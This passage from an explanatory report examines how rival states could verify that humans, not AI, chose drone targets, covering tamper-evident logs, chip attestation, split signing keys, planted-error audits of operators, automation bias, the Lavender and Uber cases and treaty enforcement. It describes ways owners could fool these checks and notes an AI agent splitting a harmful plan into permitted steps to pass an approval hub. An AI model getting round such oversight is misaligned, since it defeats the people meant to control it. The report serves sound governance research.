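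| Zhang | A prototype | Typical delay under 1.3 milliseconds per action | An owner with full control of the computer can rebuild the log |
| Seyedkazemi Ardebili | Experimental software | Rejected all three kinds of tampering tried; captured about 65% of the types of evidence expected | Whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record |
| Figuera | A protocol, with speed tests of its cryptography | Little about use in practice | No receipt if the agent avoids participating services or they collude with its operator |
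| Brömme | A proposal | Nothing measured | Cannot recover events that nobody captured |

The weaknesses in the last column are worse between rival states than within a company. Zhang's design protects an owner against a misbehaving agent, but a rival worries about the owner, who has full control of the computer and holds the signing key. Sello relies on the receiver of each action as a reasonably neutral witness, but the receiver of a drone attack is the enemy, which may have reasons to lie about it.

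### What a rival could learn

Suppose a state sends its rival the newest root every hour throughout a war and hands over selected entries a year later. The rival can be sure that each of these entries existed by a particular hour and that nobody has changed it since. But it cannot tell from the log whether a person made the recorded decision, or whether the log includes every attack.

The rival could check whether the attacks it has documented itself appear in the log. The formula for random audits applies here too, so if 300 randomly chosen attacks are all in the log, the rival can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are missing. But it can document only the attacks it knows about, and a state that wanted to hide some would leave out those with few surviving witnesses, so the true share of missing attacks could be higher.

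A state that expects this test has reason to log its autonomous attacks with false approvals instead of leaving them out. This still helps the rival somewhat, because the state has to commit to each false approval within the hour, before it knows which attacks somebody filmed or which wrecks the enemy will recover. If the log shows that an operator approved a target while the drone was in flight, but the recovered wreck has no receiver, the mismatch is evidence that the state falsified the approval.

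## Proving which software ran and requiring a human key

A drone's owner can log a false approval because the owner's software writes the log. In remote attestation, a chip that the software cannot alter reports which programs the drone has loaded. If the drone could prove that it was running software that waits for an operator's approval, a rival would not have to rely on the owner's word.

### How a chip reports its software

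*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the internet's common terms for attestation. The attester is the device that reports on itself. The verifier checks the report against a list of approved values, and the relying party acts on the result. For example, a bank's server might refuse to serve a computer that fails the check. In the drone example, the drone is the attester, a treaty body could be the verifier, and the rival government would be the relying party.

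When the drone is switched on, a small program in permanent memory hashes the next program before starting it, that program hashes the one after it, and so on. A security chip combines these hashes, called measurements, in a register that works like a hash chain. Software can add a measurement to the register but cannot remove one without restarting the drone.

Suppose the drone loads three programs called BOOT, CORE and WAIT, and WAIT blocks firing until an operator approves. A real system hashes each program in full, but the toy hash from earlier uses only the name. The register starts at 0.

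| Program loaded | Its code | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| BOOT | 57 | 57 |
| CORE | 07 | 3 × 57 + 7 = 178, so 78 |
| WAIT | 32 | 3 × 78 + 32 = 266, so 66 |

The verifier sends a fresh random number, say 19. The chip combines it with the register, 3 × 66 + 19 = 217, which reduces to 17. It signs 17 with its private key, 7 as in the earlier signature example, and gets 8. It then sends back the register value, 66, and the signature, 8.

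The verifier combines 66 and 19 itself and also gets 17. It then checks the signature, 8, with the public numbers 3 and 33. Multiplying 8 × 8 × 8 gives 512, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 33. The verifier finds 66 on its list of approved values and tells the rival government that the drone has passed.

If the owner replaces WAIT with a program called FIRE, whose code is 98, the register ends at 32, which is not on the list. Replaying the old answer also fails, because the verifier now sends a different number, say 26. The signed code should then be 24, but the old signature still gives 17.

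A drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive a random number. Birkholz and colleagues also allow a signed timestamp, but this requires a clock the owner cannot tamper with.

### What a passing report leaves open

If nobody has copied the chip's private key, a pass shows that this chip reported this software at this moment. The software may change a second later. The drone took the measurements as it started up, so they may also be old when the chip signs them.

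The owner could wire a second processor in the drone to the explosive charge, and the first would still correctly report 66. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes this as the central difficulty with showing a rival any digital system, because the owner has to prove that no secret parallel system exists.

An approved value identifies a program but does not show that the program is harmless. Somebody has to examine the program itself, and a rival is unlikely to approve code it has never seen. The owner could disclose only WAIT, which might be quite short, and keep the target recognition in CORE secret. But then the rival would need to know that CORE cannot fire by itself.

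WAIT also cannot distinguish an approval sent by a person from one sent by a script. Attesting the operator's console as well would help, because it could show that the console was running no such script, but it would not reveal a second computer plugged in as a keyboard.

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, links these reports to records of what an AI agent did, who authorised it and what happened. The chip signs its software measurements together with the verifier's random number and a hash of the recorded outcome, so substituting a different outcome later invalidates the signature.

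Sokolov tested four cases. An unmodified machine responding to a fresh number passed. When Sokolov changed the measurement representing the AI model, the signature was valid but the register value was wrong, and the paper labels this result "contested". A replayed response was labeled "expired", and a forged outcome attached to a genuine signature failed. The test used a made-up action record and a program imitating a security chip, so it shows that the protocol works but not that a real chip would withstand a hostile owner.

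Sokolov's scheme uses only the record and the rules to determine whether an action was authorised. The chip can show which software recorded an approval, but who gave that approval still depends on who controls the approval key.

### When the suspect owns the chip

In civilian use, the verifier normally trusts the chip's manufacturer, which vouches that the private key is safe inside. Rival states may have no manufacturer they both trust. If the drone's owner makes the chip, the rival will suspect that the owner kept a copy of the key. If the rival makes it, the owner will worry about a hidden off switch in its weapon. In the working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes that each side distrust any processor it did not make at home, even after inspecting it.

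The owner can also work on the device in private for as long as it likes, and attackers with physical access have defeated such protections before. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call the record of hardware security features mixed at best and add that hardware flaws typically cannot be fixed after manufacture. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) surveyed ways to check a chip from design through production and found that none was sufficient alone.

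Conversely, an enemy that captured a drone and extracted its private key could sign a false report that the drone had been running FIRE.

One way to detect tampering with monitoring equipment is to put it in sealed containers and watch it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites the IAEA's cameras, which sit in housings that reveal tampering, and recommends placing each camera in view of another.

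For AI data centres, Baker and colleagues suggest monitoring devices that both sides vet and perhaps develop together. The design would be open and as simple as possible. The owner would scan the devices and take a random sample apart to look for spying equipment. The other side would rely on seals and regularly inspect a sample of them. Many of the technologies in their report do not exist yet or have not faced a serious attack.

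In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing an AI chip and a separate "guarantee processor" in a casing that erases their keys if anybody breaks in. The processor could enforce rules that only a group of states acting together could change. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security.

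Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway intended to avoid the need for a processor that both sides trust. The gateway hashes all data entering or leaving a data centre and sends the hashes to the rival through an optical fibre. A passive splitter, which contains no software, gives the data centre's owner an identical copy of the signal, so the owner can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the rival received nothing else. The gateway is still a design, but the researchers expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

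These schemes are designed mainly for buildings. Cankaya's scheme requires continuous monitoring of the people who enter, the cables and the outer perimeter. Nobody could guard a drone that way during a battle. Petrie and colleagues consider putting their processor in drones, but say that preventing an army from swapping it out in a conflict is "a very difficult problem". Even for data centres, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that the strictest audits, which combine surprise inspections, attestation and destructive tests of sample chips, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

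The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that five years of serious work could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable. It expects the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons to improve only from "very limited" to "limited" over the same period. Attestation therefore looks more promising for software that proposes targets from a data centre at headquarters than for the drones that attack those targets.

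One of its more speculative ideas is that a drone's chip would keep a fingerprint of the AI model it had loaded, so investigators could read the fingerprint from the wreck without recovering the model itself. That would make wreckage much better evidence of what the drone was running, if the chip survived and the rival trusted it.

### Weapons that stay locked

A state could build a weapon that cannot fire until a person supplies something the weapon lacks, instead of proving afterwards that a person decided. The United States began fitting nuclear weapons with coded locks, called permissive action links, in the 1960s. These weapons will not arm without the right code, which the crew does not have until a higher command sends it.

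Two-person rules prevent anybody from acting alone. In the launch centre for American Minuteman missiles, two officers have to turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

These precautions protect a government from thieves, accidents and its own disobedient officers, so the government wants them to work, but it may want to get around a human-decision requirement. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed that the Air Force had for years set the missiles' unlock codes to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denied it. To an inspector, a lock with a code that everyone knows would look the same as one with a secret code.

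A nuclear code also unlocks the whole weapon, which would be too broad an authorization for a drone that chooses among targets after launch. The drone's firing circuit would need a new approval for each attack, signed for that drone and one target and valid for perhaps a minute.

Cryptography can divide the power to sign such an approval between people. The earlier private key, 7, can be split into 4 for the operator and 3 for the commander. To sign the code 8, the operator multiplies four 8s together, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 4. The commander does the same with three 8s and gets 17. Multiplying the two results gives 68, and dividing that by 33 leaves 2, the same signature the full key produced earlier, though neither person ever had the full key. Real systems use very long random shares. Some need only two of three holders to sign, so a unit can still act if one of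 them is killed or out of contact.

The drone's firing circuit could check this signature and block firing without it. But a single computer could hold both the 4 and the 3.

### Keeping the key away from the machine

Companies already let AI agents use people's credentials. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities. The others run them on shared keys (45.6%) or on credentials inherited from people.

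A better arrangement stores the key in a separate token that never releases it and signs only after checking a fingerprint or PIN. Birkholz and colleagues describe this arrangement for FIDO, a standard for logging in to websites. Because the token checks the fingerprint, the website never sees it and needs to know that the token is genuine, which attestation can show. A program that has taken over an operator's console could ask the token for a signature but could not supply the fingerprint. A PIN is weaker because the program might record it if the operator types it on the console.

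This stops a machine from taking the key against its owner's wishes, but a state that wants the machine to have the key can still provide it, because the state issues the tokens and could make some that skip the fingerprint check. The rival therefore again needs hardware it can trust, though a token is much simpler than a drone's computer and stays at the control station, where inspectors could examine it. Even a perfect token would show only that someone's finger was present, and that person may have approved the attack without reviewing it.

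The lock also has to control the only route to the explosive charge. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers having a neutral party examine a weapon's design to confirm that the onboard AI cannot fire it. It doubts that states would accept such an intrusive inspection. It also notes that a state could get around the restriction by having an automated system elsewhere send the firing signal.

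The restriction would still have some value, because a drone that needs an outside signal can be jammed even if no person is sending the signal.

### Asking an outside institution

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes removing an AI agent's power to carry out certain actions. The agent can still plan freely, but a separate hub decides whether those actions go ahead.

Suppose an agent wants to install new software. It declares this to the hub, which gives the request a random identifier. The agent then collects signed statements from three independent services: one that tests the software, one that handles reviews and one that scans for security flaws. Each statement includes the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent cannot reuse it for another request. The hub checks the signatures and applies a fixed rule. In the paper's example, the rule requires passing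 tests that cover at least 80% of the code, two approvals, and no remaining review comments or serious security flaws. The hub refuses the request if anything is missing.

The agent cannot forge the statements because it does not have the services' keys. But the hub only checks who signed a statement, not whether it is true. If the review service reports two approvals that came from a program instead of a person, the installation still goes ahead. An agent might also divide a harmful plan into steps that are each allowed. Salfeld-Nebgen has built a proof of concept. The worked examples concern software and medical prescriptions, where a delay of a few seconds is usually tolerable.

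A hub run by a treaty body would give a rival unusually good evidence about drones. The treaty body would see every request before the attack, and a drone whose firing circuit depended on the hub could not attack without leaving a record. An army is unlikely to accept this in wartime, because the hub could leak the target, refuse permission or go offline, and an enemy would have a strong reason to attack it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly objects that an adversary might use shared emergency controls over AI to gain an advantage in a war.

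Joint control is easier to accept for slower decisions. Petrie and colleagues suggest that several states might have to approve a large new AI training run, which can wait for a meeting, unlike a drone attack. For attacks, a state would be more likely to run the hub itself, perhaps in a part of the defence ministry outside the chain of command. That could stop a unit or supplier from skipping the human approval, but a rival would have little more reason to trust the ministry's hub than its drones.

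## Telling a real decision from a rubber stamp

Even if the fingerprint token, the log and the recorder all work, they cannot show whether a recorded approval was a real decision or a rubber stamp, meaning an approval given without real judgement.

### One shift, two explanations

An operator reviews targets that a computer recommends. In an eight-hour shift, the computer makes 200 recommendations, and the operator approves 198 and refuses two. The operator therefore spends at most 144 seconds on each recommendation, on average.

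A careful operator with a good machine would produce these figures. If 99% of the 200 recommendations were right, two were wrong, and the operator found both.

A careless operator with a worse machine could also produce a log of 198 approvals and two refusals. If only 90% of the machine's 200 targets are right, 20 are wrong. The operator glances at each target for five seconds, ignores the screen the rest of the time, and refuses two targets at random to look conscientious. The operator still approves at least 18 wrong targets.

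An auditor could tell a careful operator from a careless one by planting 20 known errors among the 200 recommendations, such as a school bus labelled as a troop carrier. If the careful operator spots 90% of errors, they will refuse about 18 of the 20. A careless operator who refuses 1% of targets, regardless of what is on the screen, has an 82% chance of refusing none of the planted errors. If passing requires refusing at least 15 of them, the careful operator passes 99% of the time, and someone who spots only half the errors passes 2% of the time.

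### Running a planted-error test

Airports already test their staff this way. Software inserts pictures of guns and bombs into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices.

With weapons, a missed error could kill somebody, so the console would have to block any attack on a planted target after the operator approved it. The program that blocks the attack must be able to identify planted targets, so the owner could make it warn the operator. A treaty body could use a simulated shift instead, but the operators would know it was a test and check more carefully than usual.

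The planted errors should also be about as rare and as hard to spot as real ones. Planting 20 in one shift would raise the good machine's error rate from 1% to about 11%, which anyone might notice. Planting one per shift for 20 shifts would avoid this. The state would want to choose the errors itself, because inspectors who knew which mistakes its machine makes would also know how to fool the machine. But the state could then choose errors that are easy to spot.

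A second program could also find the errors and tell the operator what to refuse. The operator would pass without judging anything, so auditors would still need evidence that a person was doing the checking.

A single missed error is little evidence that a person merely rubber-stamped a decision, because considered decisions can also be wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Snipers, a machine-gun team and radio intercepts all seemed to confirm an enemy position. After considering these reports, Ramos authorised the platoon to fire at what turned out to be the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

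Auditors also have to count how many sound recommendations an operator refuses, since anyone can catch every planted error by refusing everything. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates a person's ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones from their readiness to accept one. Suppose 20 of 200 recommended attacks are wrong. A strict operator refuses 18 of the wrong ones and 18 of the right ones. A lax operator with the same ability refuses 12 of the wrong ones and two of the right ones. The lax operator makes 10 mistakes and the strict one makes 20, but the lax operator approves eight wrong attacks instead of two.

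*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) used this method and found that people kept a strict threshold when they judged without an AI recommendation, but accepted more readily when they had one. More expert participants were better at telling correct from incorrect, but their thresholds shifted too. An audit of overall accuracy alone would miss this shift.

When errors come to light, auditors can check who caught them. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports who caught errors in three experiments run by a person and a team of AI agents. The person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that one group of agents introduced. These low shares don't prove inattention, because another agent may have caught an error before the person looked. The records also omit errors that nobody found.

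### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount information that contradicts it. It can lead a well-meaning operator to rubber-stamp that output without being ordered to.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed annotations suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A console that lets an operator approve with one click but requires a written reason for refusal therefore makes rubber-stamping more likely.

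*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a military setting. It tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, some of it deliberately wrong, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

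In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. In the rounds where the advice was wrong, the estimates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets also responded more to whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing", switching in 8.5% of trials when told it had and 4.6% when told it had not.

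Training may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot establish that. The cadets also did better in the practice rounds, and nobody's life depended on their answers. Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials, although some participants may have been confident in their first answer. Rejecting a machine's correct advice can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues recall that the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

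They also cite a review that found people made more of these errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. An army that improves its targeting software may therefore make its operators worse at catching the mistakes that remain.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. Three of the nine gave experts realistic tasks and found much weaker bias. Soldiers choosing targets have a large stake in the result, but they may be exhausted and under pressure to approve quickly.

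### Time, screens and refusals

Other evidence of judgement is easier to collect than the response to planted errors, and easier to fake.

| Evidence | How an auditor would measure it | How a party could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Time from the target's appearance to the operator's choice, and whether hard cases take longer | Lock the approve button for 60 seconds, or longer for hard cases |
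| Information displayed | Replay the screen and check which sources the operator opened | Tell operators to open every file, whether or not they read it |
| Power and time to refuse | Compare the steps needed to approve and refuse, the time left to stop the attack, and the later careers of people who often refuse | Protect refusal on paper, then punish it under another pretext |
| Rate of refusal | Divide refusals by recommendations | Set a quota, or add absurd targets for operators to refuse |

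Even honest measurements can mislead. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) recorded the actions, gaze and bodily signals of 36 people doing programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes made hidden mistakes, and tested whether they found the mistakes. Participants who missed mistakes were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it. An auditor who measured only time or effort could easily mistake such checking for good judgement.

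A better display may not help either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how people check an AI agent's work. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Showing people less doesn't solve the problem, though. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing only its final output.

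An operator's power to refuse depends on their superiors as well as the console. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overseers know they may override the machine, train on cases where it is known to be wrong, and suffer no career penalty for slowing the work down. An auditor could check the training records fairly easily. Career penalties are harder to detect, because a commander can give another reason for denying a promotion.

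*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) used agreement rates to measure automation bias in an experiment on parole decisions. Whether frequent agreement is a good sign depends on whether the AI is usually right, and refusal rates have the same weakness.

### Lavender

The best-known allegation of rubber-stamping in war concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to process intelligence about people in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said the system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants and, at its peak, marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

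About two weeks into the war, the officers said, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred targets and found that Lavender had identified 90% of them correctly. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man, and having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

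If this account is right, the check was nearly useless against the most likely errors. It could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civil defence worker. If an auditor had planted 20 such men on the list, the officer would probably have approved them all. The officer also described superiors shouting for more targets, which would have made refusal harder.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed targets. In a longer statement, updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that a human analyst must examine each target independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander must decide whether to strike. It also says its procedures forbid approving strikes by category without assessing each one.

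The army's statement does not by itself refute the officers, because it describes the army's rules, whereas they described what they did. The army also denied using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist. But Human Rights Watch (2024) cites a 2023 presentation in which an Israeli officer described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", and believes the tool was Lavender or was built on the same technology.

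The officers' accounts are also uncertain, and Fortune (2024) could not verify them. Kahn and colleagues think that the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably incorrect, and that strikes reflected the confidence level commanders had chosen to accept. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

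Even if everybody agreed on the twenty-second figure, it would not show whether an approval was a real decision. Twenty seconds may be enough for an officer confirming a file that colleagues spent days preparing, but it is far too little if nobody has examined the intelligence. Logs of which sources the analysts opened before each approval would be much more informative, but the army has not published any.

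### Uber's dismissed drivers

A court has examined a similar claim by Uber, which deactivated the accounts of drivers it accused of fraud. The drivers lost their income from the app and asked for the data behind these decisions under the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing.

Uber replied that people had made the decisions. Its software flagged possible fraud, and a risk team then investigated. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the case's first hearing, records that two employees had to agree before a driver lost an account.

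According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that the team's work in Kraków was much more than a "purely symbolic act". Nobody had contacted the drivers or heard their side. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent.

The court therefore looked for evidence that a real investigation would probably have left, and counted its absence against Uber. Requiring two signatures was not enough, since two people can approve a machine's recommendation as carelessly as one. A company could produce better evidence by phoning every driver and ignoring the answers, but it would also be suspicious if the calls never changed a decision.

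The court ordered Uber to disclose the data. According to Eurofound, an EU agency, the court also rejected trade secrecy as a reason for withholding information needed to explain the decisions. That October, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber fined €584,000 for lack of transparency in automated firing* (2023). Rival states have no such court to order disclosure, but they could agree in a treaty that a state claiming human judgement must produce evidence of it, and that failure to do so counts against the state.

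### Approving a batch

Requiring a separate approval for every attack may be the wrong remedy for rubber-stamping. A commander who spends an hour studying 12 fuel depots and then orders drones to destroy them has made a real decision about each depot, even if nobody approves each strike just before it happens. Asking somebody to approve the strikes again, one by one, might not make anyone think about them more carefully.

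*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* argues that, in office software, approving each action separately may invite automation bias, while approval for a batch with a defined scope can still be checked. In its example, a person approves several documents for one recipient at once, and the approval lists a hash of each document. The paper does not test whether people judge batches better. Batching also does not add review time. In an hour, a person can spend five minutes on each of 12 depots, but only 1.8 seconds on each of 2,000 targets.

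In *What Makes Human Control Over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini propose that the required control depend on the weapon and its use. By default, a human would choose each target, perhaps from several that a program suggests. For targets known and mapped in advance, a program could select the target and a human would only have to approve it, since people had already made the targeting decision during planning. For defensive guns such as Phalanx, they think a human veto might be enough.

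They reject the Dutch view that planning a weapon's use gives commanders sufficient control over it. Planning works poorly for targets that appear after launch, particularly among civilians. A commander who permits attacks on "any truck on this road before 18:00" may have thought hard about those limits but has not chosen a particular truck.

An auditor could test both kinds of advance decision. For a list of depots, the auditor would compare the list with what the drones hit, and add a school to the list to see whether the commander removes it. For the road, the auditor could plant a false traffic report, such as one showing a refugee convoy due at 17:00, and see whether the commander changes the limits. As with individual approvals, the commander must not know which information is false, and the test must not endanger anyone.

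The reported approval of Lavender's lists was also a kind of batch decision. If the sample contained 300 people and 90% were correctly marked, the true error rate was probably between 7% and 13%. On a list of 37,000, that would mean roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people were wrongly marked, and the sample could not show who they were. The officer who described the 20-second checks also said that the army lowered the rating needed for an attack on days when it was short of targets, and the 90% figure would not apply on those days.

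On this account, people decided what error rate to accept but did not seriously consider most of the individuals on the list. A treaty that required a human to choose each target would forbid this. If it required only that humans set the limits in advance, auditors would have to judge the sample and the threshold, and the 20 seconds would matter much less.

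## What follows when a state is caught

Suppose an audit works, and the treaty body concludes that no person chose the target of a drone strike. If it reaches that conclusion eight months after the strike, the attacker may still hold the village it took that night.

In January 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé asked in *Foreign Affairs* what should happen "after detection". He argued that even a state that is very likely to be caught by inspectors will cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, compares this argument with the next forty years of arms control and finds that the problem had "changed hardly at all".

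Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, considered four consequences for a violator. World opinion could turn against it, and the injured country could react politically, restore the military situation that would have existed without the agreement, or go further. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because "memory is so short". Restoration is also a weak deterrent. Iklé summed up the violator's view of it as "heads you lose, tails we're even", since a violator gains if it isn't caught and is no worse off than without a treaty if it is.

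Iklé's objection is too pessimistic about a state that values the agreement. In the earlier drone example, the violator loses 2 every year by going back to the old situation. The objection applies fully to a state that never expected to gain from mutual restraint. To deter such a state, the others must threaten to leave it worse off than it was before the treaty, and they have to pay for extra weapons and accept a more dangerous rivalry.

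Deterrence also fails if nobody acts on the evidence. The 11% detection threshold calculated earlier applies only if punishment always follows detection. If punishment follows only one detection in five, the threshold rises to about 56%.

Other governments may not believe the accuser. Roberts recalls that the Reagan administration failed to convince many allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. Chayes (2006) cites the satellite images of trucks in Iraq that Washington wrongly presented as mobile weapons laboratories. Governments that believe the evidence may still not care enough to act. According to Roberts, Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's.

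Even united action may not put enough pressure on a state to make it comply. Roberts found few cases of restored compliance without a change of regime, and Syria has since fit the pattern. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, describes a decade of failed efforts to bring Syria into compliance, which ended only when a new government promised full cooperation in 2025.

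### From suspicion to response

The Chemical Weapons Convention has one of the most detailed procedures for handling a suspected violation. Its treaty body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), is also Altmann's model for autonomous weapons. The right-hand column shows how the same steps might work for a drone attack.

| Step | Chemical Weapons Convention | Disputed drone attack |
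|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | A state doubts that another is complying | An army sees 200 drones hit moving vehicles within a minute |
| Consultation | The suspect has 10 days to answer questions | The owner explains who approved the attacks |
| Request for records | Experts may examine the available data | The treaty body checks recordings against stored hashes |
| Challenge inspection | Inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice | Inspectors visit the control station and its drones |
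| Finding | A council of 41 states reviews the inspectors' report | The treaty body judges whether a person decided |
| Response | Members can suspend the violator's rights or go to the UN Security Council | Members choose from the responses compared below |

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The host may get only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border. It can protect unrelated secrets, but it must give enough access to settle the question. The convention's Executive Council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive only if three quarters of its members (31 states) vote to do so within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. The council can also consider making the accuser pay for an abusive request.

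No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The OPCW's staff cannot start one themselves, because only a member state can request it. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) notes that Washington repeatedly accused Iran of violations without requesting an inspection. In April 2018, a US-led coalition bombed Syria a week after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead.

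The poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020 shows why states hesitate. Laboratories in three countries and the OPCW identified a nerve agent from the Novichok family, which the Soviet Union developed. RFE/RL's *In Aftermath Of Navalny Poisoning, Chemical-Weapons Group Tiptoes Toward Unprecedented Step* (2021) explains that Russia could make the small amount needed almost anywhere and clean up afterwards. An accuser would need to be nearly certain where to look, and choosing the right building might expose the spy who had identified it. If inspectors found nothing, the accuser would lose credibility. Tucker adds that the accused might demand an inspection in return.

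Britain and 44 other countries chose consultation, the mildest step. Two days later Russia produced a 235-page document and put its own questions to Germany, France and Sweden (Meier and Kelle 2021). A state accused over a drone attack could likewise demand the records of every suspicious strike by its enemy.

The OPCW has instead investigated through special missions, which can take years. In July 2020 its council considered a finding that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" Syrian forces had carried out chemical attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* calls the finding the OPCW's first formal charge of this kind against a member. Members later suspended Syria's voting rights and restored them in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).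 Members can also weaken the OPCW by not paying. In November 2026 it lacked a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because of unpaid American contributions, as Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*.

A challenge inspection would be even less useful against a drone fleet, because twelve hours' notice, which is little time to clean up a chemical plant, would give a state plenty of time to reload the permitted software.

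A request for records looks more promising. The accuser loses little if the suspicion is wrong, and need not expose a source. The treaty body could include the suspicious attack in a random batch of 60, so the owner would not know which one had raised suspicion. But if the recordings stay with the owner until they no longer matter to the fighting, the treaty body may not learn whether the suspicion was right until after the war.

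### The missile that ended a treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States privately told Russia in 2013 that it suspected a violation, and in July 2014 it publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile but gave no details. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the State Department identified the missile, the 9M729, only in December 2017. By then Russia had begun deploying it, as the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* records.

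Russia denied the charge and accused the United States in return. NTI (2019), an American non-profit, lists a Russian complaint from July 2014 about the Mk-41, a launcher that the United States was installing on land for missile defence. Warships use the Mk-41 to fire cruise missiles, so Russia argued that the land version could fire them too. The United States replied that the land version lacked the necessary software and equipment. As with the switchable drone, an outside observer could not see what the software allowed.

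The United States could not easily publish its evidence without revealing what its intelligence agencies could see. The evidence was also complicated, because only two sets of tests taken together showed that the missile was banned. In November 2018 Dan Coats, then director of national intelligence, said that Russia had flown the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Russia had then, he said, flown it less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher.

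Sharing intelligence privately did help with allies. DW's *Russia's controversial 9M729 missile system* reports that Washington gave NATO its intelligence and that the alliance backed the accusation in December 2018. That was more than four years after the accusation became public, and governments outside the alliance still had to trust the alliance's word.

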